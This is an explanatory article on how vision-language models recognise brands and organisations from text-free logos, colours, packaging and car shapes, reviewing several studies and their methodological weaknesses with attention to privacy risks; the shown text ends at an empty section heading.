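# Whether vision-language models can identify brands and private organisations from logos, colours and packaging

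## How a model gets from a picture to a name

A vision-language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can often identify a brand from a symbol, shape, colour scheme or package, even when the brand's name isn't in the picture. Shoppers use this to find products they have seen, such as a pair of shoes. But a brand or emblem in the background of a photograph can also help identify someone's employer, school or address. The privacy risk depends largely on whether models can also recognise private entities, meaning organisations, households or people with little public presence, such as a small firm or a local school.

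Incidental cues are details that reveal an identity although the photographer did not take the picture to show them. For example, a photograph of a new kitchen worktop might include a cereal box with its name turned to the wall, a sports bag with a curved tick on its side, and a works lanyard with its badge face down and a small emblem woven into its blue and orange strap. No words are legible, yet a viewer could still try to name the cereal, the bag's brand and the employer. Identifying the cereal would reveal what somebody in the house eats for breakfast, which hardly anyone minds, and identifying the bag would reveal little more. But if only one employer uses that strap and emblem, the picture may reveal where someone in the house works.

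### From pixels to words

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a projector and a language model.

The image encoder cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The approach goes back to Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who applied the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to a sequence of patches instead of words in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14, which gives 16 × 16 = 256 vectors per image. For the later stage, where fine detail matters, they doubled the resolution to 448 by 448, which gives 1,024 vectors. If a small object such as the emblem on the lanyard takes up a twentieth of the picture's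 width, it is about 11 pixels across at the lower resolution, less than one patch. At the higher resolution it is about 22 pixels across, which still gives the model little detail.

The projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format that the language model uses for text. The language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector of fixed length. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced the early open model LLaVA, the projector is a single matrix **W**. It multiplies the visual features **Z** to give **H** = **WZ**, a set of visual tokens with as many dimensions as the language model's word vectors. Newer projectors are a little more elaborate. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that also compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual token.

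The language model then receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the user's question, and writes an answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the picture, the question and the words already written. This process does not need a logo detector or a list of brands. If the answer to "What bag is that?" contains the word "Nike", it is because "Nike" was a probable next word given those visual tokens. A name based on weak evidence therefore reads as fluently as one based on strong evidence.

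Not every current model follows this layout. Brown and colleagues point out that the developers of Kimi K3 trained its encoder from scratch along with the rest of the model, and that others have dropped the encoder altogether. Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified, for example, has no encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), it projects raw pixels almost directly into the language model, with one token for each 48-by-48-pixel region. Whatever the layout, the model has to learn in training which name goes with a symbol.

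### Why a symbol acquires a name

Older image classifiers chose from a fixed list of categories, so they could never name a brand that wasn't on the list. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) instead trained a system called CLIP to match images with the text that accompanied them, using 400 million pairs they collected from the internet.

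In each training step, CLIP receives a batch of N images and their N texts. One encoder turns the images into vectors and another does the same for the texts. Training adjusts both encoders so that the two vectors in each of the N true pairs point in similar directions and those in the N² − N false pairs do not. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared the true pairs with more than a billion false ones.

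A model can learn to name the tick on the sports bag without anyone labelling the tick or mentioning it in a caption. Across the web, the word "Nike" accompanies pictures of shoes, shirts, shopfronts and athletes that have little in common except, very often, the tick. An encoder that gives the tick a distinctive vector, close to the vector for "Nike", will match more pictures to their texts, so training favours this encoding. A bottle's contour or a cereal's colour scheme can acquire a name in the same way if enough captioned pictures show it.

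Famous brands are more likely than private entities to meet that condition. Radford and colleagues built their dataset by searching for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume. Such a list would easily include a global sportswear company but not a small plumbing firm, though a few pictures of the firm's vans may be in the dataset because their text matched other queries. The firm belongs to the long tail, the many entities that each appear rarely in training data.

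Later training can strengthen the link between a picture and a name. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes replacing thin web captions with generated descriptions that identify the main entity in the picture as well as its appearance and setting. The developers sampled prominent entities more heavily and kept a smaller share of obscure ones for breadth. The projector also affects this link, because it is trained to bring pictures of logos close to the words for them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on it in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*.

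### What in a picture can point to a name

Readable text is the most direct cue. If the badge on the lanyard lay face up, the model would only have to transcribe it, which would show that the model can read but not that it can identify an organisation by sight. The kind of logo used in a test matters for the same reason. Li and colleagues sort logos into pure text (a stylised word), hybrids (a word with a symbol) and pure symbols. Only pure symbols, such as the tick on the bag, remove reading from the task.

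Trade dress is the look of a product apart from its name and logo, such as a bottle's contour or a car's grille. Lawyers use the term more widely. The International Trademark Association's guide *Trade Dress* counts packaging and even a shop's décor as trade dress, depending on the jurisdiction. This section separates packaging and colour from product shape because a photograph can show one without the others. The cereal box, for instance, shows packaging and colour but not the product.

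Colour is the hardest cue to tie to a single brand. The U.S. Supreme Court explained how it can identify one in *Qualitex Co. v. Jacobson Products Co., Inc.* (1995), a trademark case about dry-cleaning press pads. Qualitex had made its pads in the same green-gold for decades when a rival began selling pads in a similar shade. Justice Breyer, writing for a unanimous court, held that a colour alone can serve as a trademark. He reasoned that an invented word like "Suntost" on a jar of jam signals a brand at once, while the jam's orange colour does not. But customers may learn over time to associate a colour with one maker, particularly if it is unusual in its context, like pink on insulating material.

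Breyer was writing about customers, and the ruling is no evidence that a model has learned any of these associations. Part of his reasoning still applies to models, because colour helps identify a company only in combination with a type of product. Pink may point to one company when it is on insulation, but not by itself. Similarly, thousands of organisations use the lanyard's blue and orange, and the strap narrows the possibilities only because it is a work strap with an emblem on it.

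Surroundings are everything else in the frame, such as a uniform on a chair, a bus timetable on the fridge or the building across the street. They are seldom enough on their own to identify a name, but they can narrow a list of forty candidates to two.

### Three routes to a name

A model may get from these cues to a name by learned association, by reasoning over several cues, or by lookup.

A model can name a brand directly through learned association. The visual tokens for Nike's tick logo make "Nike" probable, and the model writes it. This needs no outside help, but it depends entirely on what the training data contained.

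When no single cue is enough to identify an organisation, a model can reason from several. It might infer that the emblem on a lanyard resembles a wave, that the colours suggest a utility company, and that the bus timetable is for a particular county, and then name the water company that serves that county. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes two models, o3 and o4-mini, both since withdrawn from ChatGPT, that could crop, zoom and rotate a photograph while reasoning. This helps with an emblem smaller than a patch if the original photograph is sharp enough. OpenAI also warned that a misread image could make the final answer wrong even when the reasoning was on track. If the "wave" on the lanyard were really a bird, for example, plausible inferences from it would lead to the wrong company.

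With lookup, the model relies on outside records instead of its own memory. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), a model can select a region of the picture, run a reverse image search on it, read the titles and addresses of the resulting pages, open one, and search again in words. Consumer products do much the same. Interviewed for *Ask a Techspert* (McHugh-Johnson, 2026), Google's Dounia Berrada compared the AI model to a "brain" and the visual search system to a "library" of billions of web results. The model picks out the objects in a photograph and searches for all of them at once. Stein and Rincon wrote in *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually* (2025) that Google's system also picks up "subtle details and secondary objects", which would include the lanyard on the kitchen counter.

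Reference matching, one form of lookup, identifies an entity by comparing the photograph with stored example images. It works even if the model has never learned the entity's name. Anyone with a folder of labelled photographs of local companies' lanyards could match the strap against them. Searching a list of names is a different method. In *KAFA*, Jia, Narayana and colleagues (2023) built a list of about 110,000 brands, companies and organisations to help identify the brands in advertisements. Their system first looks for those names in the advertisement's text. If that fails, for instance because the logo has no text, it uses CLIP to compare likely regions of the image with the names on the list. The list gives the system more possible answers, but the visual comparison still relies on CLIP having learned what each brand looks like.

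The difference is large for private entities, because learned association requires many captioned pictures in the training data, whereas lookup may succeed with a single labelled picture on a page that a search engine can find. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training the model on examples of image and text search to encourage it to search when an entity is unfamiliar. A correct name alone therefore does not show whether the model learned it or looked it up, so an experiment has to control web access for its results to be evidence of what the model has learned.

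### Recognition, linkage and attribution

Naming the employer is not yet finding the workplace, and neither is the same as knowing something about the person who lives in the house. Three steps are involved:

1. Recognition goes from a visual cue to the name of a brand or organisation. The strap and emblem belong to a certain water company.
2. Linkage goes from that name to one particular place, branch, school or workplace. The lanyard comes from the company's treatment works outside a certain town.
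3. Attribution goes from a brand, organisation or place to a claim about a person. The owner of this kitchen works there.

Each step needs evidence that the previous one does not supply. The emblem may identify the company but not the site, because all thirty of the company's sites use the same one. Even if the model gets the site right, the lanyard may belong to a visiting sister or date from a job that ended two years ago. Better image recognition would not settle that, because the photograph does not show whose lanyard it is.

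If every step has to be right, the probability of the whole is a product:

P(all three) = P(recognition) × P(linkage, given recognition) × P(attribution, given both).

With invented values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, the result is 0.27, so a model that is right about the company nine times in ten would be right about the whole chain roughly one time in four. Some inferences carry less risk of error because they skip the middle step. For example, "someone here works for the water company" doesn't depend on a particular site.

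Which step is harder also depends on the entity. A model has probably learned the emblem of a coffee chain, but it needs further evidence to link a paper cup to one of the chain's thousands of branches. A village school's crest is much harder to recognise, but once a model has the school's name, linking the crest to a site takes almost no further evidence, because the school has only one.

A model that correctly names an organisation may still fail to recall what it has learned about it. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) describes answering a factual question about a picture as a two-hop problem, in which the model must form a representation of the entity from the image and then recall facts about that entity. The researchers first had each model identify the main subject of a picture and discarded the examples it got wrong, so that failing to recognise a glacier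 would not be counted as not knowing which country it is in. Linkage from memory depends on the second hop, so a model's score for naming organisations does not measure how well it can say where they are located.

### How a test can flatter a model

In a closed-set test the model picks from a given list of names, while in an open-set test it must supply the name itself. If a tester shows the cereal box and offers four names, three of them shampoo makers, a model that has never seen the box can still get it right by elimination. Chance also helps. The standard advertising test that Jia and colleagues used offers 15 possible messages for each advertisement, three of them correct, so blind guessing succeeds one time in five. They also ran harder versions with up to 1,000 candidates.

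CLIP by itself is closed-set, because someone has to supply the names it compares a picture against, even though those names can be any words. A model that writes its own answers can take an open-set test, which is closer to the situation of a stranger looking at the kitchen photograph without a list of local employers. Open-set answers are harder to mark, because the tester has to decide whether to accept the maker's name when the question was about the cereal, and how to score "possibly a utility company".

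A false positive is an answer that names a brand where there is none. If the tick on the bag is plain decoration, a model that answers "Nike" has produced a false positive. Mistaking one real brand for another is a different error. Li and colleagues instead use the term for answers that report written words in a logo without text, so by their measure an answer can be a false positive even when it names the right brand.

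A test that contains only branded objects cannot detect false positives in which a model names a brand for an unbranded object, and a closed-set test with no "none of these" option forces the model to name a brand for every object. How far a name can be trusted depends on how often these false positives occur. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs of bags show a real brand, and a model names 90 of those correctly. If it also names a brand for one in ten of the 900 plain bags, it adds 90 wrong names, and half of the brands it reports are not there.

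## Logos that contain no words

In October 2025, Li and colleagues used text-free logos, such as a tick on a sports bag, to measure how often models report written words that aren't there. They counted even the correct brand name as an error, so their error rates are also indirect evidence that models recognise the logos.

### The logos and the scores

Li and colleagues took their logos from *LogoDet-3K* (2020), a dataset of 158,652 images with about 200,000 hand-annotated logos in 3,000 categories. Two trained annotators sorted the logos into pure symbols, hybrids and pure text. The line between a symbol and a letter isn't always clear. Li and colleagues use McDonald's golden arches as an example of a logo without letters, but the arches also form an M.

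The study tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and the smaller open model LLaVA-1.6. All four are more than a year old, so the exact percentages may not hold for current models. A model scored a point on a pure-text logo if its answer matched the words exactly, and on a pure symbol or hybrid if it reported no text that wasn't there.

| Type of logo | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-1.6 |
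|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure text (words matched exactly) | 99.80% | 99.80% | 99.80% | 99.50% |
| Hybrid (no false text) | 96.59% | 96.98% | 95.41% | 80.05% |
| Pure symbol (no false text) | 47.29% | 45.69% | 44.39% | 33.87% |

When shown pure symbols, o3 reported nonexistent text in about 53% of cases and LLaVA-1.6 in about 66%. Li and colleagues say they sampled 50 to 200 logos for each condition. Even with 200, an error rate near 53% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the test is too imprecise to rank o3, Gemini and Qwen3-VL. LLaVA's higher error rate is probably a real difference.

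Telling the models to "extract only text you can visually read" did not solve the problem. Li and colleagues also tried to restrict the models' answers to words that a separate text-reading tool had found in the image, but report that the models still produced brand names. This is puzzling, because a working restriction should have blocked those names unless the tool had wrongly detected them.

### What the errors imply about recognition

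Li and colleagues write that the models strongly tended to give brand names for pure symbols, such as "McDonald's" for the arches. They do not report how often the named brand was correct, so readers cannot convert the error rate into a recognition rate. If o3 reported text for 53 of 100 pure symbols, some of those 53 answers might name the wrong brand. It might also have recognised some of the other 47 logos but correctly described them as having no text. The true recognition rate could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

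LLaVA's result is another reason not to treat false text as a straightforward measure of recognition. By that measure LLaVA, the weakest model in the test, would be the best at recognising logos. It seems more likely that LLaVA is worse at distinguishing what it recognises from what it reads.

More direct evidence comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether familiarity with a subject makes models miscount. The researchers first checked that five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, knew the subjects in their original form. All five models identified every logo, covering three car brands and two shoe brands. The researchers then altered the logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked the models to count the stripes or other elements. The models were right 17.57% of the time on the shoes and 0.44% on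 the cars. Across the whole benchmark, which also covered subjects such as animals and flags, about three-quarters of answers would have been correct for the original version.

A model that answers "three" when the shoe has four stripes has presumably recognised Adidas and answered from memory. A model might therefore give the famous brand's name when shown a near-copy of its logo, although Vo and colleagues did not ask which brand the altered logos belonged to. They also tested only five very well-known brands, with logos shown on cars and athletic shoes, and the product may have helped the models identify the brand. Removing the backgrounds from the altered images raised average counting accuracy across the benchmark from 17.05% to 38.14%, so the models were using more than the altered detail.

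Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested a larger set of brands in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. In an open-set test, they showed models pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos and asked for the subject's name. Logos made up 3.8% of the 15,395 pictures, or about 585. LLaVA-1.5 named 343 of them (roughly 59%), a larger LLaVA-1.6 model named 416 (roughly 71%) and Qwen2-VL named 462 (roughly 79%). But Cohen and colleagues note that the brand's name often appears on the logo, so these figures include logos that the models could have named by reading the text.

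Asking models to name the brand behind each pure symbol in LogoDet-3K would avoid both problems, because the test would cover many more than five brands and no logo would have its name written on it. Li and colleagues may already have most of what they need, since they have the models' answers and the dataset sorts its logos into categories.

### Colour, shape and the Hard-60 set

Li and colleagues also grouped the pure symbols by their main colour. Scores barely differed between colours. For example, o3 avoided false text on 48.00% of black or white logos and 50.13% of yellow ones. Because every picture still contained the symbol, these results don't show whether models can identify a brand from colour alone. Testing that would require showing a brand's colours without its logo. Testing product shape would similarly require removing the logo from the product, as in *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*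 (2025).

Li and colleagues grouped the logos by shape and found that all four models reported false text most often on circular logos and least often on irregular ones. For o3, the share without false text was 44.93% for circles and 48.99% for irregular shapes. They suggest that many circular logos belong to highly recognisable brands, such as car makers. That would fit the idea that false text partly reflects recognition, but gaps of two to four percentage points are too small to settle the question with samples of this size. The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems if they all saw the same logos.

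The paper gives conflicting descriptions of Hard-60, a further group of 60 difficult logos. The main text describes them as logos with cursive or decorative lettering that even people find hard to read, while an appendix describes them as symbol-only logos in which at least one model had repeatedly reported text. The main text's description fits the results better. The models scored between 86.67% and 98.33%, which would be strange for textless logos chosen because models reported text in them. Most of the published examples also contain words, such as "agnès b." and "Hot Wheels".

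If the Hard-60 logos do contain words, the models' high scores may be partly due to recognising the logos rather than reading them. Li and colleagues found that models frequently gave a clean, standard brand name even when the lettering was unreadable. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (Shu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that models often respond to ambiguous text in a scene with plausible but wrong words. A model can therefore give the exact words in a famous logo without having read every letter.

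### Distorted and partly hidden logos

Li and colleagues distorted logos in nine ways. They blurred them, sharpened them, inverted their colours, mirrored them horizontally and vertically, rotated them by 90 degrees, 180 degrees and a random angle, and covered parts of them with black rectangles (occlusion). Only occlusion made a large difference. Under the other eight distortions, o3, Gemini and Qwen3-VL scored between 96.9% and 99.1%, and LLaVA scored about 91%. Under occlusion, o3 scored 59.1%, Gemini 58.8%, Qwen3-VL 57.2% and LLaVA 50.6%.

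These figures mostly concern reading text in logos. The table's caption refers to text logos, and scores near 98% can't come from pure symbols, on which the same models scored below 48% without any distortion. Li and colleagues conclude that false text persists when logos are distorted, but they don't give separate results for pure symbols, so their figures don't show whether a blurred or upside-down tick would still lead a model to answer "Nike".

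Occlusion matters most for incidental cues, because objects in the background of a photograph are often partly hidden. The paper is inconsistent about how much of each logo the rectangles covered. According to the main text, each of up to three rectangles could cover 30% of the logo's area, so together they could hide 90% of it. According to the appendix, each could be up to 30% of the image's height and width, which is 9% of its area, so three would hide at most 27%. A drop of about 40 points would be unsurprising if most of the logo was hidden, but would suggest a serious weakness if nearly three-quarters of it was still visible.

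### Switching off part of the projector

Li and colleagues then looked for the source of the false text inside LLaVA-1.6, the only one of the four models they examined internally. They focused on the visual tokens that the projector passes to the language model. Each token is a list of several thousand numbers, and each position in the list is called a dimension. They wanted to know whether a few of these dimensions were responsible for most of the false text. The procedure had five steps:

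1. They showed the model pure-symbol logos and recorded *y* = 1 if it reported text and *y* = 0 if it did not.
2. For each logo, they averaged the *N* visual tokens into a single vector, **z** = (**Z**₁ + … + **Z***ₙ*) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.
3. They trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict *y* from **z**.
4. They ranked the dimensions by how much weight the probe gave them, ignoring whether the weight was positive or negative, and kept the top 32. Adding more brought no further benefit.
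5. They set those 32 dimensions to zero in every visual token before it reached the language model, and tested the model again.

The probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p(*y* = 1 | **z**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **z** + *b*))

Here **w** contains one weight for each dimension and *b* is a constant. Over *M* logos, training chooses the weights and the constant that minimise

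−(1/*M*) Σ [*y* log p + (1 − *y*) log(1 − p)] + λ Σ |*wⱼ*|.

The first sum is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on the size of the weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The probe is called sparse because the penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe relies on only a few dimensions.

Setting the 32 dimensions to zero cut the rate of false text on pure symbols by 29.6 percentage points, while accuracy on real text fell by 3.2 points. When Li and colleagues set 32 randomly chosen dimensions to zero as a control, the results changed by less than one point. If the error rate started at 66%, as in the main test, the model would still have produced false text for more than a third of the symbols.

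The probe alone shows only that certain dimensions predict false text. Changing those dimensions also changed the answers, which shows that LLaVA's false text depends on them, at least in part. The random control makes it unlikely that removing any 32 dimensions would have had the same effect.

The control has a weakness, though. The selected dimensions may carry larger values than most, in which case setting them to zero would disrupt the model more than removing 32 random ones. A better control would use dimensions with similarly large values. Li and colleagues describe a fallback method for when training a probe is not feasible, which picks the dimensions with the highest average activation. Running it alongside the probe would have been a useful comparison.

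It is also unclear whether removing the 32 dimensions stopped LLaVA from recognising the brands or only made it less likely to report their names as visible text. Asking the altered model "Which brand is this?" would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such test. The difference matters for privacy, because a model that no longer claims to see the word "Nike" might still be able to identify the bag's brand.

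The experiment also does not show that the association between a logo and a name arises in the projector. In LLaVA, all visual information passes through the projector, so an intervention there could reduce false text even if the encoder had learned to distinguish the tick and the language model supplied the name. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as "not a full causal proof".

Experiments by Cohen and colleagues suggest that the language model often does much of the identification. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on two pictures and copied the internal state of the visual tokens from one run into the other at a chosen layer of the language model. For instance, they could start with a picture of the basketball player LeBron James and insert the state from a picture of Spotify's logo. When they copied the state at any layer up to the 14th, the model always named the inserted subject. From about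 layer 20, it named the original subject instead, because by then the information about the subject had passed from the visual tokens to the rest of the sequence.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues stopped the language model from updating the visual tokens until after layer 20, so the tokens stayed as the projector had produced them. One newer LLaVA variant could still name almost half of the subjects it normally recognised, and another could name just over 30%. The projector's output already contained enough information to identify those subjects, while the rest needed further processing of the visual tokens inside the language model. The tests included people, landmarks and paintings as well as logos, and used different versions of LLaVA from the one Li and colleagues studied, so the proportions may differ for text-free logos.

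### What a logo brings with it

Models may associate a logo with more than a name. *SLANT*, an early study of this by Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024), looked for logos that mislead CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers collected about 87,000 logo images from a web dataset, pasted them into the corner of other pictures and measured how often CLIP gave a particular wrong answer. Some multicoloured logos made it report a traffic light, and adding the Adidas logo to a photograph of a person made it label the person "greedy". Logos that misled CLIP also affected LLaVA, which used CLIP as its image encoder.

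These are extreme cases, because the researchers searched a very large collection for the logos with the strongest effects. Logos picked at random made little difference. The test of personal qualities was also closed-set and offered pairs of opposites, so a model could not reply that a photograph does not show whether someone is greedy.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied how models associate news publishers with credibility. They made screenshots of news articles that were identical except for the publisher shown at the top, and asked models whether this was a credible news source. They measured the answer as the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", in log-odds. A value of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and +3 means "Yes" is about 20 times as likely as "No".

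Using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they compared the effect of a publisher's name in plain styling with that of its logo:

| Publisher | Name | Logo |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | +6.32 | +4.76 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | +6.00 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | +4.63 |
| BBC | +3.91 | +5.92 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | −0.12 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | +0.94 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | −1.08 |

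Names and logos gave similar rankings, with the four higher-rated publishers ahead of the four tabloids in both. Liao and Cao treat the logo results as evidence of a visual association that does not depend on readable text. But some of these logos are made of letters. The BBC's is "BBC" in three blocks, so Li and colleagues would presumably class it as pure text. A model could get the publisher's name by reading such a logo, which weakens these results as evidence about text-free logos.

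Liao and Cao also built a benchmark, CueTrust, to compare the influence of a cue with that of the article's evidence. They gave each article a well-sourced version and a version with warning signs, such as anonymous sources and sensational language, and fitted the equation

credibility = β₀ + β(cue) × cue + β(content) × content.

Dividing the size of β(cue) by the size of β(content) gives an index. An index above 1 means the cue affected the model's answer more than the quality of the evidence did. The test covered seven models and five cues: the publisher's brand (its name or logo), its web domain, the article's author, an expert quoted in the text and the page layout.

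The index for brand ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 and was above 1 in five of the seven models. The index for web domain was above 1 in four. It never reached 1 for a famous journalist's byline or a named expert, and it reached 1 for page layout in only one small model. Publisher identity therefore had a strong effect in most of the models. The domain test used only nytimes.com and infowars.com. When Liao and Cao tested InfoWars by name, it scored far below all the tabloids in the main experiment, so the domain and brand results are not directly comparable.

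If a publisher's name, logo and web address all have a similar effect, the model may have a single internal representation of the publisher that any of them can activate. The similar rankings for names and logos are consistent with this. So are the results of an experiment in which Liao and Cao copied internal states between runs that differed only in the publisher's name. They traced the credibility judgement to layers 19 to 21 of the model's 28, and found that information about both the publisher and the article's content affected the answer through these layers.

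But separate representations of the name and the logo could produce the same pattern if both were linked to credibility. Liao and Cao describe the effects of the name and the logo as separable and additive, and for some publishers the two scores differ considerably. The National Enquirer's logo scored 3.51 points higher than its name. The layers they identified also seem to represent credibility in general rather than any particular publisher, since an adjustment that lowered the credibility of the original publishers also worked on outlets that weren't used to find it.

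Liao and Cao did not copy internal states between a run with a logo and a run with the corresponding name, which would be a more direct test. Researchers could copy the state produced by a text-free logo, such as Nike's tick, into a run with another brand's written name, then ask who makes the product, where the company is based and what it sells. If the answers consistently switched to Nike, that would be much better evidence that the symbol and the word lead to the same representation.

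## Cars with the badge removed

The tests on text-free logos always left the symbol in the picture. A car without its badge still has its grille, headlights and body outline, which are all part of its trade dress. In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (December 2025, revised 2026), Malarz, Manjak and colleagues tested whether these features are enough to identify the maker. They mainly asked whether developers can stop image generators from drawing branded products. To check that a brand was gone from a picture, they needed a model that could recognise it without a logo.

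### The BMW test

The researchers took 99 generated images of BMWs and removed the round BMW badge by inpainting, which replaces part of a picture with plausible new content. They then asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL that reasons in writing before it answers, to pick one of twelve brands or "no brand". It picked BMW for all 99 cars, both with and without the badge.

The model didn't need the roundel to recognise these cars, but it isn't clear what it used instead. In an example that Malarz and colleagues published, the headlights and BMW's double "kidney" grille appear in the model's written reasoning, but such reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer. Painting out the grille as well would show how much the model depends on it.

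The main weakness of the test is that BMW was always the right answer. A model that answered "BMW" for any car without a badge would also have scored 100%. Malarz and colleagues report no equivalent test on Audis or Toyotas with their badges painted out, so the result doesn't show how well the model can tell different makes of unbadged car apart.

The list of options made the task easier too. Only three of the twelve brands were car makers (Audi, BMW and Mercedes), so the model just had to match the grille to one of those three or to none. BMW's grille is also among the most distinctive in the industry, and a maker with less distinctive cars would be a harder test.

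Finally, the pictures of cars came from an image generator. A generator trained on many captioned photographs of BMWs will tend to draw a typical one, with the grille in full view. Malarz and colleagues describe the 99 images as high-fidelity, so they probably included no unconvincing BMWs. By contrast, a real car in the background of a photograph may be an old model, seen from behind and half hidden by a hedge.

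Researchers have been identifying real cars by their shape for years. *Toward Unified Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification and Automatic License Plate Recognition* (2026) describes a 2023 system that analysed headlights, grilles and bumpers, and a 2020 dataset with 2,019 car models from 180 manufacturers. That work relied on labelled pictures of cars. *Video-based Vehicle Surveillance in the Wild* (2025) instead applied general vision-language models, including GPT-4o, to footage of real vehicles. Its system also retrieved the most similar-looking car from a collection of web images, a form of reference matching meant to make the answers more reliable. Cars on the road normally have their badges on, so success on this footage wouldn't show that a model can identify a car without one.

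### The wider comparison

Malarz and colleagues also compared ten vision-language models on 2,400 generated images. Half showed branded products, and half came from prompts that named no brand. The models again chose from the twelve brands and "no brand".

For comparison, the researchers trained one object detector for each brand. Object detectors are smaller networks that draw boxes around the things they have learned to find. Human annotators had marked the logos, written brand names and trade dress in 400 images per brand.

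The first two columns of figures below are for the best of four prompts, and the last column gives the false-positive rate averaged over all four. The detectors don't use a prompt, so they have only one false-positive rate.

| Model | Accuracy | False positives | False positives, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 90.80% | 21.28% | 19.72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 89.20% | 25.90% | 27.46% |
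| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 90.80% | 19.40% | 22.20% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 89.49% | 33.33% | 54.02% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7b | 85.95% | 46.84% | 58.57% |
| Gemma-3-4b | 84.01% | 55.64% | 55.94% |
| Trained detectors | 54.34% | 13.96% | – |

The models differed much more in false positives than in accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-13b was only about one percentage point less accurate than Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, but it named a brand for a third of the unbranded images with the best prompt and for more than half on average. The wording of the question evidently matters a lot for some models.

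Malarz and colleagues credit Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's low rate to its reasoning. It did better than the 8B version that answers without reasoning first. But with the best prompt, the 4B model, which is half the size and also doesn't reason first, was as accurate as the Thinking model and had slightly fewer false positives, so the benefit of reasoning is uncertain.

The paper's text also appears to say that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had a lower false-positive rate than the detectors, but its table shows that the detectors wrongly named brands less often. Their overall accuracy was far lower, however. According to Malarz and colleagues, the detectors were good at finding logos but struggled with trade dress in unfamiliar settings.

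### A problem with the percentages

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's two percentages can't both describe the same balanced set of images. If the model named a brand for 21.28% of 1,200 unbranded images, it made about 255 errors on those alone. But an accuracy of 90.80% on all 2,400 images allows only about 221 errors in total. With *h* as the hit rate, the share of branded images that the model identified correctly, the figures would require

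0.9080 = ½ × *h* + ½ × (1 − 0.2128),

which gives *h* = 1.029, or a hit rate of 102.9%.

The definitions don't resolve this. Malarz and colleagues define the false-positive rate as the percentage of non-branded images that a model classifies as containing a brand. They calculate accuracy "based on human labels", and an appendix describes it as the ability to assign the correct label among the benchmark's classes. The accuracy figure may cover a different selection of images, or human annotators may have reclassified some of them, for example because a prompt for "a car" had produced something with a kidney grille. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of images. For instance, 90.80% of 2,400 is 2,179.2, and neither 2,179 nor 2,180 rounds to that percentage. Some of the totals were probably different from those stated.

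The comparison between models may still be sound if the researchers scored them all the same way. But nobody can work out the hit rate from these figures, and 90.80% is not the probability that the model is right when it names a brand.

### How often a brand name would be right

That probability depends on how common the listed brands are among the things the model is shown. Suppose a fraction *p* of items carry a listed brand, the model correctly names a fraction *h* of those, and it names a brand for a fraction *f* of the rest. The share of its brand answers that are right is

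*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the model correctly names every item that carries a listed brand (*h* = 1) and wrongly gives a brand name for 21.28% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 items carry a listed brand, the model gives 100 correct names and about 192 wrong ones, so about 34% of its brand answers are right. If 500 carry one, it gives 500 correct names and about 106 wrong ones, so about 82% are right. The table adds a rarer case and repeats the calculation with Gemma-3-4b's false-positive rate.

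| Items with a listed brand | Right, if *f* = 21.28% | Right, if *f* = 55.64% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 82% | 64% |

These figures do not measure how the models perform on real photographs. The assumption about *h* is generous, since a model that missed some branded items would have a smaller share of right answers. *f* could be too high or too low. Some generic prompts may have produced objects that resemble a branded product, which would make the model's "mistake" reasonable. This is more likely because, as Malarz and colleagues found, newer generators draw brand features more readily than older ones. Real household objects might cause fewer false positives, or more if they are blurred or partly hidden.

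Still, fewer than half the objects in an ordinary photograph carry one of these twelve brands. A tester who uses a balanced set, in which half do, and reports only accuracy will make a model's brand identifications look more trustworthy than they would be in somebody's kitchen.

### What the list of options does

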